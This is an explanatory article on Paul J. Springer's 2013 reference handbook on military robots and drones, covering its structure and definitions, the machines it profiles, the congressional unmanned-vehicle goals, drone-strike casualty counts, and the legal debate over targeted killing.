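# Paul J. Springer's "Military Robots and Drones: A Reference Handbook" (2013)

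## What is the handbook, and for whom was it written?

*Military Robots and Drones: A Reference Handbook* (2013) is an introduction to unmanned weapons by Paul J. Springer, a military historian at the US Air Force's Air Command and Staff College in Alabama. ABC-CLIO, a reference publisher in Santa Barbara, California, published it on 9 January 2013. Booksellers list it at 312 pages, while East Carolina University's library catalogue lists twelve pages of front matter and 297 of text.

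The publisher says the handbook is for high-school and college students and interested general readers, and that it gives them "the foundation necessary for further study". Gale, which sells e-books to schools and libraries, lists its level as ninth grade through the last year of college, or roughly ages 14 to 22.

Such readers had few other places to start. Anita Slack, in *Sources*, the review column of an American librarians' journal, reported that her university library in Indiana held very little on military robotics, and that most of the comparable titles she found on Amazon and a book supplier's list dealt only with ethics or with technical detail. One exception was *Wired for War* (2009) by the political scientist P. W. Singer. Sean McCafferty, in *Military Robots* (2016), a monograph for the US Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, recommends both Singer's book and Springer's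 as overviews for laypeople. He writes that Singer looks for the wider implications of robots in war and despairs a little at what he finds, while Springer's book "reads almost like an encyclopedia" and has no thesis as such. The closest McCafferty found to one was a remark in the preface about the need to "manage the proliferation and utilization" of military robots.

### From prisoners of war to robots

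Springer was born in Iowa in 1975. He studied psychology at Texas A&M University, became an academic historian, and completed his doctorate there in 2006. His first subject was the treatment of prisoners of war, which *America's Captives* (University Press of Kansas, 2010) follows from the American Revolution to the War on Terror.

In the preface to a later book, *Outsourcing War to Machines* (2018), Springer explained how he came to study robots. From 2006 to 2009, during the worst of the fighting in Iraq, he taught history at West Point, the US Army's academy for officer cadets. Most of his cadets went to a war zone within a year of graduating, and too many of them died there. He wrote that the weight of those deaths no doubt pushed him to take a post at the Air Command and Staff College, which educates mid-career officers. When he told his dissertation adviser, Brian Linn, about the move,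 Linn told him to start examining "some topics that the Air Force cares about". Springer followed the advice and began publishing on twenty-first-century warfare while still writing about the nineteenth-century Army. The handbook was his first book in the newer field.

Springer came to the subject through a change of employer, with no background in engineering and no campaign to promote. He wrote the handbook while working for the U.S. Air Force, which flies the best-known armed unmanned aircraft, the Predator and the Reaper. When it came out, he was an assistant professor of comparative military studies. His Foreign Policy Research Institute profile lists his teaching subjects as leadership, strategy, terrorism and military history.

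Springer's training shows most clearly in his decision to begin the book with Homer. Slack found the historical material remarkable and credited Springer's background for it. Springer later explained this kind of approach in *Outsourcing War to Machines* (2018), where he complained that too many books on military robotics lack historical context, so their readers might suppose the machines simply appeared over Afghanistan one day and began firing missiles at terrorists. The handbook's first chapter had already provided that kind of context.

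### Eight chapters on a fixed plan

The handbook belongs to Contemporary World Issues, an ABC-CLIO series in which each volume introduces students to one disputed public question. Each volume begins with an account of the subject's history and controversies, followed by a chronology, short biographies, data and documents, a directory of organizations, and a list of further reading. Springer later wrote a volume on cyber warfare for the same series.

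Springer's first chapter, "Background and History", has ten sections. It starts with definitions, then covers imagined machines, automata (clockwork figures that imitate living things), power systems and factory robots before reaching the Second World War. McCafferty cites page 11 for that war's wire-guided German explosive carriers and radio-controlled Soviet tanks, and page 22 for the Predator's entry into service in 1994. So Springer takes about ten pages to get from Homer to the 1940s, and about ten more to reach the Predator, the aircraft that most of his readers would have heard of. Other sections cover robots in popular culture and the universities where much of the research took place.

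Chapter 2, "Problems and Controversies", comes closest to argument. Two of its eight section headings directly concern ethics or law: one covers autonomous robots and lethal force, the other robots and the laws of war, the international rules on conduct in armed conflict. Another section deals with asymmetrical wars, in which one side is far stronger than the other. Most of the rest concern building and buying machines. One covers whether to mass-produce robots or design them for special tasks. Another covers "gold plating" and "requirements creep", procurement officers' terms for adding features a weapon does not need and for letting the list of demands grow during development. Judging by the headings, Springer counted cost, fragility and bad purchasing among the controversies, though a philosopher or a human-rights lawyer would probably have left them out. The headings do not show how many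 pages each topic received.

The third chapter surveys military robotics by region, with separate entries for fifteen countries outside the Americas. Little continuous prose follows it. The chronology in chapter 4 extends well beyond the armed forces, and Slack notes that it runs from the first mathematical computing machines to the robots of car factories. Chapter 5 consists of nineteen biographical sketches. Computer scientists and roboticists make up the largest group, including Alan Turing, Marvin Minsky and Helen Greiner, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot and the only woman on the list. The chapter also profiles Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama, two defense secretaries and the novelist Isaac Asimov, but no scholar of the ethics or law of war.

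Chapter 6 contains seven official documents and profiles of eighteen machines. The directory in chapter 7 lists nineteen organizations, nearly all of which buy, design or build robots. They include DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as well as Boeing and Honda. The directory omits the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, and all human-rights groups, so a student who relied on it alone would find no critics to contact. The last chapter lists books, journals, government publications and websites, and a glossary and an index follow it.

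This plan makes the book easy to consult but hard to read as a single account of any subject. The Predator's history, for example, is in chapter 1, its profile is in chapter 6, and its manufacturer, General Atomics, is in chapter 7. Sketches of the two presidents who sent it to kill people are in chapter 5. The legal questions come up in chapter 2, but the speech in which the State Department's lawyer defended the strikes is in chapter 6. The arrangement works well for a student who needs a date, a specification and a primary source for a paper. But it leaves an author little room to build an argument over several chapters, which may be part of why McCafferty found no thesis.

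### Robots, drones and autonomous weapons

Springer begins his first chapter with a section defining robots and drones. People use both words loosely, and much of the later dispute about these weapons depends on which machine a speaker means.

The word "robot" comes from a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. In technical usage, it means a machine that senses its surroundings and decides how to act on what it senses. One example is the Global Hawk, a very large American reconnaissance aircraft. As Springer described it in *Outsourcing War to Machines*, it does the vast majority of its flying without human input, and to stay in the air it must sense its altitude, its speed, the weather and any nearby aircraft. But it flies only where its operators order it to go, and people control its sensors over the target. McCafferty uses "robot" more broadly, to include remotely piloted machines.

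A remotely piloted aircraft has a human pilot who is not on board. The Predator is the standard example. Its pilot sits in a control station, possibly on another continent, and the aircraft cannot fire a missile unless a person deliberately commands it to. Military writers call this "man in the loop". They contrast it with "man on the loop", in which the machine runs itself while a human watches and can step in, as with the Global Hawk's takeoffs and landings. "Man out of the loop" means the machine acts without human supervision.

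"Drone" is the most troublesome of these words. In everyday speech it covers any unmanned vehicle, usually an aircraft, that a remote operator flies or that follows a programmed route. By 2018 Springer was calling it by far the most misused term in the field and reserving it for machines that carry out a set of instructions with no autonomy, such as the target aircraft that gunners practise on. The Lightning Bug, a jet that the US Air Force sent over North Vietnam to take photographs, mostly along preprogrammed routes, fits both definitions. Newspapers also call the Predator a drone, but it does not meet Springer's later definition.

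Springer objected to calling a Predator a drone mainly on moral grounds. He wrote that doing so "grammatically absolves the operator", as though airstrikes simply happened. Even under his strict definition, it is unclear whether a cruise missile is a drone. Springer thought it might be, but he cited Richard M. Clark, who argues that it is not, because it flies only once and is really a very advanced projectile.

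Jumbert and Sandvik (2016) point out in *The Good Drone* that the military and the drone industry have both insisted on names other than "drone", such as "unmanned aerial vehicle" and "remotely piloted aircraft". Springer thus shares his employer's preference, although his reason for it places more responsibility on the person at the controls. It is uncertain whether he already held this view when he wrote the handbook, whose title fits both the narrow and the broad sense of "drone".

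An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends warships against incoming missiles, can work this way because a missile may arrive before a sailor can react. Springer wrote in 2018 that no country had yet fielded a fully autonomous machine with permission to kill, except in defensive roles like this one.

Autonomy also comes in degrees. In the same book Springer used a scale of ten classes that Kenzo Nonami and four fellow engineers had devised for autonomous machines. The first class is remote guidance, which the Pioneer, a small reconnaissance aircraft, had certainly achieved by 1986. The second requires a machine to monitor its own condition, and the Predator began reporting checks of its own systems to its operators in 1995. Machines in the third class adapt to failures and flight conditions. Springer's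 example is the Global Hawk, which has corrected its own course since 1998. The handbook profiles all three aircraft, so some of its most prominent machines are examples of the scale's lowest classes.

Governments have never agreed on one definition of an autonomous weapon. In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) compared the official definitions of states and of bodies such as NATO and the Red Cross. They found that each definition emphasizes different features of the weapons and so leads to a different approach to the legal and ethical problems. The definition many people now quote, a system that can select and engage targets once activated, comes from a Pentagon directive issued in November 2012, when Springer had almost certainly finished the handbook.

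### When the text closed

The handbook was published in January 2013, but its contents are older. The latest documents it reprints, an Air Force plan for buying aircraft and a Congressional Budget Office study of unmanned aircraft, both date from 2011. Springer's entry for John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", gives his dates as "1927–", with no year of death. McCarthy died in October 2011, so Springer probably wrote the entry before then. He and his editors could have overlooked the news, though they did record the deaths of Herbert Simon in 2001 and Arthur Cebrowski in 2005.

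The book's Library of Congress catalogue number begins with 2012. Publishers usually request these numbers during production, and Gale gives 2012 as the copyright year. Springer therefore seems to have done most of the writing by the autumn of 2011, and ABC-CLIO spent much of the following year producing the book. He may have made small additions during that time.

By the autumn of 2011 the United States had been firing missiles from Predators for ten years and the Obama administration had set out its legal defense of the practice, so Springer could draw on both. But the international argument over autonomous weapons had barely started. Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, its call for a ban on "killer robots", in November 2012. Two days later, seven weeks before the handbook went on sale, the Pentagon issued a directive that was the first American policy on autonomy in weapons.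 The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups that want a treaty against such weapons, began its public work in April 2013, three months after the book came out.

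## Which machines, countries and events does it record?

Springer's historical record spans nearly three thousand years and ends in about 2011. Histories of robots often start with Homer. In the *Iliad*, the smith god Hephaestus owns wheeled tripods that roll to the gods' assembly by themselves, and golden handmaids that can think and speak. NIE Online's *Robotics timeline*, a chart for schools, dates these automata to about 800 BC. The handbook's only biography of an automaton maker is of Jacques de Vaucanson, an eighteenth-century Frenchman who built a mechanical duck and later tried to automate silk weaving.

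Springer evidently arranged the early sections of his first chapter by theme, since he discusses factory robots before he discusses the Second World War, even though General Motors installed the first one, an arm called Unimate, in 1961. From the war onward, the sections are mostly in chronological order, continuing through "Cold War Robotics" to "Fielding Military Robots".

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2012), a briefing for members of Congress, covers much of the same period. The Firebee, an American jet, began as a target for gunners in the 1950s and gathered intelligence in the 1960s. Israel then led the world in drones for many years. Its successful use of them over Lebanon in 1982 prompted US Navy Secretary John Lehman to acquire some, and in the 1991 Gulf War American battleships used one of these, the Pioneer, to find Iraqi targets for their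 guns. Interest in ground robots grew out of the same war. McMillan and McPhee (2014), in *An Analysis of the First Fifteen Years of the Department of Defense*, a thesis on the Pentagon's ground-robot programs, write that troops who saw the aircraft at work recognized that similar machines could be useful on land. During the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, the Pentagon's stock of unmanned aircraft rose from 167 in 2002 to nearly 7,500 in 2010.

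A chronology of weapons alone would look different. Robert Bruce, writing in *Small Arms Review*, starts with the bomb-carrying balloons that both sides are said to have launched in the American Civil War. He counts land and sea mines as primitive autonomous weapons, then lists the Kettering Bug, a pilotless American biplane of the First World War, and the German V-1. His list shows how armed forces learned to deliver explosives without sending a person along. But a mine only explodes when something triggers it, and the list doesn't cover how machines came to recognize objects or choose a route.

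The computing and factory entries that Slack noticed in Springer's chronology help explain where a company like iRobot came from, which Bruce's dates alone do not. iRobot grew out of the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT and sold both robot vacuum cleaners and bomb-disposal robots. A later book, *Warfare in the Robotics Age* (2024) by Ash Rossiter and Peter Layton, argues that private firms now drive the technology and that armed forces need to work with them more closely. Yet according to Tyler Hughes's review for Air University Press, its historical examples are military ones, namely the guided munitions of the Second World War and the CIA's drones.

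### Eighteen machines

The American armed forces used or helped to pay for every machine that Springer profiles. Several were still experimental in 2011, and their later history is a fair test of his selection. *The Drone Revolution Revisited* (Holland Michel and Gettinger, 2016) traces thirty machines that Singer had described in *Wired for War*, along with six newer ones. It covers ten of Springer's eighteen.

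| Machine | What it is | Status in 2016, from Holland Michel and Gettinger |
|---|---|---|
| **Aircraft** | | |
| Dragon Eye | Marine Corps scout plane that fits in a backpack | – |
| Fire Fly/Lightning Bug | Reconnaissance jet of the Vietnam War | – |
| Fire Scout | Navy helicopter for reconnaissance and targeting | Deployed |
| Global Hawk | High-altitude, long-range reconnaissance aircraft | Deployed |
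| Pioneer | Scout plane for ships and Marines | – |
| Predator | Reconnaissance aircraft, later with missiles | Deployed |
| Raven | Scout plane that a soldier launches by hand | Deployed |
| Reaper | Larger, faster development of the Predator | Deployed |
| ScanEagle | Small scout plane that can fly from ships | – |
| Shadow | Army scout plane | Deployed |
| **Ground vehicles** | | |
| BigDog | Four-legged load carrier | Cancelled |
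| Dragon Runner | Small scout robot that troops can throw | – |
| Gladiator | Marine Corps vehicle for combat and reconnaissance | – |
| MARCbot | Small wheeled robot for inspecting suspected bombs | – |
| MULE | Six-wheeled Army vehicle of about 2.5 tons | Cancelled |
| PackBot | Portable tracked robot | Deployed |
| TALON | Heavier tracked robot, mainly for bomb disposal | Deployed |
| **Uncertain** | | |
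| Warrior | Army aircraft or iRobot ground vehicle | – |

The handbook's heading "Warrior" could refer to either of two machines. One was an Army relative of the Predator, which the Congressional Research Service listed in January 2012 as "MQ-1 Warrior/MQ-1C Gray Eagle". The other was a tracked robot from iRobot, much bigger than the PackBot. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, was already calling the aircraft the Gray Eagle in 2011, which slightly favors the ground robot. Springer profiled eleven aircraft and seven ground vehicles if the heading means the aircraft, or ten and eight if it means the ground robot.

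The Predator is a slow propeller aircraft with a wingspan of about 17 meters and a small four-cylinder engine. It weighs about a ton fully loaded and can stay in the air for about a day. It was first used in the Balkans in the 1990s, where it watched roads for weapons shipments and photographed bomb damage. In 1996 the House Armed Services Committee supported legislation to arm it, but the Pentagon objected. By 2001 it was carrying two Hellfire missiles. To attack, one crew member keeps a laser on the target while the pilot fires, and the missile steers toward the reflected light. The aircraft has little defense against attack. In a reported encounter over Iraq, a Predator fired an anti-aircraft missile at an Iraqi MiG fighter, which then shot it down.

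At the beginning of 2012 the Pentagon had 161 Predators and 54 Reapers. The Air Force retired the Predator in 2018. The Reaper was still flying in 2025, although Defense One (2025) reported that the Air Force wanted only $26.7 million for it in the 2026 budget, down from $82.4 million in 2024.

The PackBot is light enough for a soldier to carry and runs on rubber tracks, with two rotating front flippers that let it climb stairs and turn itself upright. An operator steers it using its cameras. When troops find a suspicious object by the road, the operator can drive the robot up to it, inspect it and use a mechanical arm to move it or leave an explosive charge beside it. If the bomb goes off, the unit loses a robot instead of a soldier. The operator makes nearly all the decisions, so the PackBot barely counts as a robot in the technical sense.

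Eight of the ten machines that appear in both Springer's book and the Bard survey were still in service in 2016. Singer's thirty did much worse, with fourteen dropped or out of use. Springer wrote later and relied more on equipment that troops already had. The two machines on his list that were no longer in service were both ground vehicles. BigDog had about fifty sensors and could follow a soldier over rough country, and a heavier version took part in a naval exercise in 2014. The Marines gave it up the next year because it was too loud. The Fire Scout stayed in service, but the Navy cut its planned purchase from 177 to 61 after changes in requirements drove up the cost, an example of the "requirements creep" that Springer describes in his second chapter.

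None of the eighteen machines is a boat or a submarine. The Pioneer, ScanEagle and Fire Scout all flew from ships, but the three government offices in the book's directory specialize in aircraft, advanced research and ground robots. No heading in the book concerns vessels, so any discussion of unmanned ones must be in a section on something else. Springer could have found material for a separate section. O'Rourke (2006), in *Unmanned Vehicles for U.S. Naval Forces*, had told Congress that the Navy might eventually acquire every major kind of unmanned vehicle. H. R. Everett, a Navy roboticist, later wrote a history that covers the sea and underwater machines of the two world wars as well as those of air and land. Still, the omission was common at the time. The Bard survey contains only two vessels, and both are newer machines that Singer had not described.

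### Fifteen countries and nineteen people

The third chapter makes up for some of the American bias in the profiles. Springer gives separate entries to four European countries, six Asian ones (he counts Russia as Asian) and five in the Middle East. Besides obvious choices such as Britain, China, Israel and India, he includes Jordan and the United Arab Emirates, which a shorter survey would probably have left out. Slack thought the chapter detailed and wrote that Springer acknowledged American leadership without ignoring other countries.

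The country entries soon became outdated. China showed its CH-4, an armed aircraft that resembles the Reaper, at an air show in November 2012, shortly before the handbook came out. Iraq acquired the CH-4 in 2015 and soon used it against the Islamic State. Turkey and Iran, which each have an entry, later built two of the best-known drones of the next decade, the Bayraktar TB2 and the Shahed-136. Ukraine, which doesn't have one of its own, created a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned aircraft in 2024, as StrategyPage's *Combat Robots* reports.

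Springer's nineteen biographies focus on computing even more than his chronology does. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Herbert Simon all took part in the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. Four of the others made their careers at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and a fifth, the novelist Daniel Wilson, earned his doctorate there. The only career military officer is Arthur Cebrowski, an admiral who wanted to link ships, aircraft and troops through computer networks.

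The handbook includes politicians for what they ordered or bought. George W. Bush and Barack Obama authorized drone strikes. Leon Panetta ran the CIA during some of the heaviest bombing in Pakistan, then became defense secretary. His predecessor, Robert Gates, pressed a reluctant Air Force to send more Predators to Iraq and Afghanistan. Gates complained about the delay in a 2008 speech at Maxwell, the base that houses Springer's college.

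The sketches include scientists who imagined thinking machines and politicians who sent armed machines to war. Surprisingly, they include nobody known mainly for designing drones, not even Abraham Karem, the Israeli-American engineer whose aircraft led to the Predator.

### Arms control and procurement

The documents in the handbook concern exports, missiles and purchasing, except for a 2010 speech in which Harold Koh, the State Department's lawyer, discussed drone strikes.

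Seven governments created the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It also covers unmanned aircraft. Its members, now 35, agree to refuse most exports of any rocket or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers, as the Reaper can. The regime is voluntary, and each member interprets the rules for itself. In 2020 the United States began to treat slower drones less strictly, and Inside Unmanned Systems' *What Unmanned Systems is America's Military Buying in 2026?* describes a further relaxation to promote exports.

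The second arms-control document in Springer's book, the International Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation, dates from 2002. Countries that sign it promise restraint in building ballistic missiles and agree to announce launches in advance. It does not cover drones, so it places no limit on any machine in the book. Students may find it useful as an example of how governments can agree on rules without a treaty.

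In October 2006 the Pentagon reported to Congress on how it was developing and using "robotics and unmanned ground vehicles." A slide presentation from the same month, the Robotic Systems Joint Project Office's *Ground Robots in War* (2006), shows that the forces had only 162 robots in the program in 2004, mainly for bomb disposal. They needed five suppliers because no single company could produce that many.

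The last two documents are best read together. The Air Force's aircraft plan for 2012–2041 is one of the thirty-year forecasts that the Pentagon prepared for Congress. The Congressional Research Service quotes a forecast, apparently from this plan, that the number of large drones would grow from about 340 in 2012 to about 650 in 2021. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of policies for Congress, then calculated the cost of such growth. DefenceTalk's *Policy Options for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* (2011) reprints its June 2011 statement, which estimates that about 730 new aircraft would cost $37 billion through 2020. Air Force Magazine's *Trading Places on UAVs* (2011) breaks the Air Force's share down into 288 Reapers, 28 Global Hawks and about 200 aircraft of a type not yet chosen.

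According to FlightGlobal, the study also estimated that the Air Force could save $3.7 billion by buying a stealthier but generally less capable aircraft than the Global Hawk. The Army could save $1 billion by halving its Gray Eagle fleet and flying the aircraft remotely from a single base, as the Air Force did. The budget office warned that drones were not necessarily cheap, because their sensors were expensive and frequent crashes could wipe out the savings. A decade later, its *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems* found that drones generally cost less per hour to operate, but that their purchase price could reduce this advantage.

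### The one-third goals

The remaining document, the defense authorization for fiscal year 2001, contains well-known targets for unmanned vehicles. In Section 220, the U.S. Congress made it "a goal of the Armed Forces" that one-third of the aircraft in the "operational deep strike force" be unmanned by 2010, and one-third of "operational ground combat vehicles" by 2015. Congress also reserved $100 million for demonstration programs and told the Pentagon to report on its plans by the end of January 2001.

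Later writers often made this sound much broader. The National Academies wrote in a 2002 report on Army ground robots that Congress had required at least one in three future Army systems to be unmanned. Machine Design's *Uncle Sam to mobile robot makers* put the figure at 30 percent of the whole US military. But Congress set a goal, with no penalty for missing it, and the definitions at the end of the section make it quite narrow.

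"Deep strike" meant the F-117 and B-2, the Air Force's two stealth bombing aircraft, plus at least thirty unmanned combat aircraft that could get through working enemy air defenses. For thirty drones to be a third of the fleet, there would have to be sixty crewed aircraft. Every drone also had to be recoverable and reusable, which ruled out cruise missiles. The only ground vehicles that counted were those the Army bought through Future Combat Systems, a huge program to replace its armored vehicles with a networked family of new ones.

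The armed forces missed the aircraft goal completely. By 2010 they had more than two hundred armed Predators and Reapers, but these were reconnaissance aircraft with missiles added, too slow and visible to survive against serious air defenses. The only purpose-built combat drones in the Congressional Research Service's January 2012 inventory were two Navy aircraft marked "Demonstration Only". The crewed part of the fleet had shrunk to about twenty B-2s after the Air Force retired the F-117 in 2008, so ten suitable drones would have made up a third of the total, although the law's definition still called for thirty. No suitable drone was publicly known to be in service.

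The total number of military drones suggests much more progress, but mostly because it includes the Raven. The Pentagon owned 5,346 Ravens, more than 70% of its unmanned aircraft. They are hand-launched planes that weigh about two kilograms and carry a camera, while Congress had asked for something closer to a robot bomber.

The ground goal depended on Future Combat Systems, whose first equipment the National Academies had expected as early as 2010. In April 2009 Gates announced that he would cancel the program's crewed vehicles, and the Army soon ended the whole program. A month after Gates's announcement, *The time has come for military ground robots* (Keller, 2009) still described Future Combat Systems as one of the forces that would bring ground robots into service in large numbers. The program's MULE was later cancelled too. By 2015 the Army therefore had no combat vehicles of the kind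 Congress had specified, with or without crews, so the goal of making a third of them uncrewed could not be met.

By then the Army had thousands of PackBots, TALONs and similar robots, which had saved lives but were not combat vehicles. Its closest thing to a combat vehicle was SWORDS, a TALON with a machine gun. The Army sent three to Iraq in 2007 but never used them in a firefight.

The United States was still well short of the aircraft goal fifteen years after the deadline. The 2026 budget proposal included $789.4 million for the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, according to Defense One. But the money was for development and prototypes, and all but $111 million of it depended on a separate spending bill. The Pentagon has also turned to much cheaper machines. Its Drone Dominance Program buys small attack drones for ground troops,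 and in 2026 the newsletter *Go Faster and Iterate* reported that the program had added reusable models that drop bombs.

The closest match to the ground robots Congress imagined is in Ukraine. StrategyPage reports that in 2025 Ukrainian combat brigades received robots that fire remotely controlled machine guns, lay and clear mines, carry supplies to the front and bring back the wounded.

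## How does it present drone strikes and weapons that choose their own targets?

Springer's chapter on controversies starts with artificial intelligence. It covers law and ethics near the end, after procurement and the "special vulnerabilities" of robotic systems, and finishes with a section on how people and machines work as a team.

This order is useful because the practical weaknesses of drones help explain why armed forces want weapons that can act alone. A remotely piloted aircraft needs a radio link to its crew. Enemies in Afghanistan could do little to disturb the Reapers' link. But as Rebecca Grant pointed out in Air & Space Forces Magazine (2014), a better-equipped opponent might hack or disrupt it, and the aircraft would then have to finish its mission unaided. Cost is another reason for autonomy. In *Cutting the Cord*, a paper he wrote as an Air Force officer on the same base as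 Springer's college, Trsek (2014) expected autonomous aircraft to need fewer people and to spare pilots the psychological strain of remote combat. A chapter confined to ethics would probably have left out these motives.

None of the headings mentions targeted killing, civilian deaths or the CIA, which ran the strikes in Pakistan, although newspapers covered the dispute over the strikes heavily in 2011. Springer may have discussed all three under asymmetrical wars or the laws of war, but most of his headings group the problems by the machines' characteristics. Critics of the strikes mainly asked who the targets were, in which countries, and who checked the decisions, and they could have asked the same about a crewed bomber.

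### How many strikes, and how many civilians?

In testimony to the U.S. Senate, Bergen (2013) counted one strike in Yemen, in 2002, and 48 in Pakistan under George W. Bush, whose sustained campaign in Pakistan began only in 2008. There were far more under Obama. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The Reaper Presidency* (2012) dates his 300th strike in Pakistan to 1 December 2012 and gives an average of one every five days over his first term. According to The Express Tribune's *US drone strikes go down in Pakistan, up in Yemen*, strikes in Pakistan peaked at 122 in 2010, then fell to 72 in 2011 and 46 in 2012, while strikes in Yemen rose from 18 in 2011 to 53 in 2012. So Springer was writing near the height of the campaign in Pakistan.

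Those yearly figures came from the New America Foundation, the Washington think tank where Bergen worked, and they were not final. Just Security's *New American Foundation (NAF) Data* (2016) shows only 101 strikes for 2010, including those in Yemen and Somalia.

Civilian deaths are much harder to count. The US government treated the program as secret, so outsiders relied on news reports, which often disagreed about who had died in a strike. New America's researchers classed the dead as militants, civilians or, when the reports were too contradictory to tell, "unknown". Bergen reported 454 to 637 civilians and unknowns among the 2,003 to 3,321 people killed in Pakistan from 2004 to mid-April 2013. Other counts differed widely. The *Long War Journal*, run by a think tank with hawkish views on terrorism, had found 138 civilian deaths since 2006, according to Mother Jones' *Our Bipartisan Apathy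 Toward Civilian Drone Deaths* (2012). In *Living Under Drones* (September 2012), law clinics at Stanford and New York University preferred the London-based Bureau's range of 474 to 881.

Some of these numbers changed without new strikes to explain the change. Bergen (2012) wrote in September that civilians and unknowns made up 33% of the dead under Bush. The following April he put the share at 47%. Bush had left office four years earlier, so New America must have reclassified some of the dead or revised its totals. Over the same months, its figure for the share under Obama rose from 11% to 16%.

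The trend is more certain than the totals, because both of Bergen's sets of figures show a much lower share of civilians and unknowns among the dead under Obama than under Bush. The Bureau's totals, reprinted in Truthdig's *More Than 2,400 Killed in Obama's Drone Wars*, also show that the average strike killed fewer people, six instead of eight. But the number of strikes rose about sixfold over the same period.

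### Koh's defense and its critics

Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, spoke to the American Society of International Law on 25 March 2010. He had been a vocal critic of the Bush administration's detention practices. Dworkin (2010), in *Obama Administration Announces Legal Basis for Drone Attacks*, called the speech the first legal defense of the Obama administration's drone policy. Inside Justice (2010) reported that Koh spent about seven of his sixty minutes on drones.

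His most prominent critic was Philip Alston, a law professor at New York University who was then the UN's independent expert on extrajudicial executions. Alston (2010) answered the American position in *Study on targeted killings*, two months after the speech. Its main passages on drones also appear in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a collection of UN experts' writing.

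In the text that Air Force Magazine keeps, Koh began by arguing that the United States could use force in self-defense, including against leaders who were planning attacks, because al-Qaeda had attacked it on 11 September 2001 and still meant to attack it. Congress had authorized such force in 2001. Whether to strike in a particular country would depend on how imminent the threat was, that country's sovereignty, and whether its government was willing and able to deal with the threat itself.

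Many lawyers accepted part of this. Jordan Paust, in *Self-Defense Targetings* (2010), cited many textbooks to support the view that a state may defend itself against a non-state group, even on foreign soil. Drake (2011), in *Current U.S. Air Force Drone Operations*, thought the American position seemed to conflict with parts of several International Court of Justice rulings.

Alston objected to how far the right extended. He wrote that outside active fighting, a state that strikes first must show a need that is "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means", which it will very rarely be able to do. UNAMA's *UN independent expert voices concerns over the practice of targeted killings* (2010) reported his warning that "it would cause chaos" if other governments claimed the same right against anyone they called a terrorist. The warning matters legally as well as politically because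 international law depends heavily on what states let one another do.

Koh's second claim was that the United States was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, the Taliban and "associated forces". He needed it because self-defense can explain why a state uses force abroad but does not settle whom it may kill there. Soldiers in an armed conflict may kill enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them. A UN report in the ICRC's online casebook explains that, outside armed conflict, human rights law forbids almost any operation whose main purpose is to kill.

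This was the weakest point in Koh's case. Alston objected that the United States was killing people far from any battle zone and had never defined the "associated forces". In 2011 the Red Cross rejected the idea of a single worldwide conflict with al-Qaeda, preferring to judge each outbreak of violence separately. Christof Heyns, who succeeded Alston, explained the reasoning in September 2013, after the handbook was published. A conflict with an armed group exists only if the group has a real command structure and the fighting is intense. Heyns doubted that the groups calling themselves al-Qaeda shared one command, and thought a few isolated drone strikes were unlikely to count as intense fighting.

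In 2002, a Predator strike in Yemen killed Ali Qaed Senyan al-Harithi, whom officials suspected of helping to bomb the destroyer USS *Cole*, and five other men in his car. Drake recounts that the Yemeni government had cooperated, and that armed villagers had killed 18 of its troops during an earlier attempt to seize suspects. Yemen's cooperation largely removed any objection that the strike violated its sovereignty. But there was arguably no war in Yemen, and Asma Jahangir, the UN expert at the time, called the strike a clear case of extrajudicial killing.

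Koh also said that American planners took great care over two principles in the laws of war, distinction and proportionality. Distinction means attacking only military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

Alston accepted the rules and agreed that a drone's long surveillance could help its operators tell fighters from civilians, but he doubted the information behind the strikes. If an informant has lied, even a precise missile will hit the wrong house. Crews thousands of miles away may know even less about a village than troops on the ground, who in Afghanistan had often been too ready to believe what people told them. He cited an American attack in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in which at least 23 civilians died after drone operators supplied faulty intelligence. The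 US military investigated that attack and published its findings, but the CIA published nothing about its own strikes, so outsiders could not test Koh's assurance. They could not test it from casualty counts either, because proportionality depends on what the planners expected when they ordered an attack.

Koh closed with replies to four objections:

- **Killing a particular leader is unlawful.** He answered that members of an enemy force are lawful targets, and recalled that American pilots had shot down the Japanese admiral who planned Pearl Harbor. The comparison helps him less than it seems to, because nobody doubted that the admiral was a combatant or that there was a war.
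- **Drones are unlawful weapons.** Koh said that the rules are the same for every weapon. Alston agreed, and wrote that a drone's missile is no different from a soldier's gun. He worried that officials who could kill at no risk to their own side would stretch the rules on whom they may kill.
- **The targets get no legal process.** Koh replied that a state owes them none in an armed conflict or in legitimate self-defense.
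- **American law bans assassination.** Koh said that a lawful killing in war or self-defense is not an assassination.

The last two answers depend on his first two claims, and give no reason to agree to someone who doubts that there was a war in Yemen or that a threat was imminent. Lobe (2010) reports that human rights groups welcomed the speech but said it left critical questions open. In August, Alston's *Statement of U.N. Special Rapporteur on U.S. Targeted Killings Without Due Process* (2010) listed some of them, including where the CIA had permission to kill, what criteria it used to choose people, and what happened after it killed civilians unlawfully.

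Judging by the contents list, none of the seven documents Springer includes is by a critic. Alston's study was more than a year old when Springer finished most of his text, and he could have given students both sides in the original words by printing a few pages of it beside Koh's speech. He may have summarized the objections in chapter 2, but a student who went straight to the documents would have found only the government's case.

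### Who answers for a machine's mistake?

People decided whom to kill in all these strikes, so there was at least somebody to question afterwards. Autonomous weapons might remove even that.

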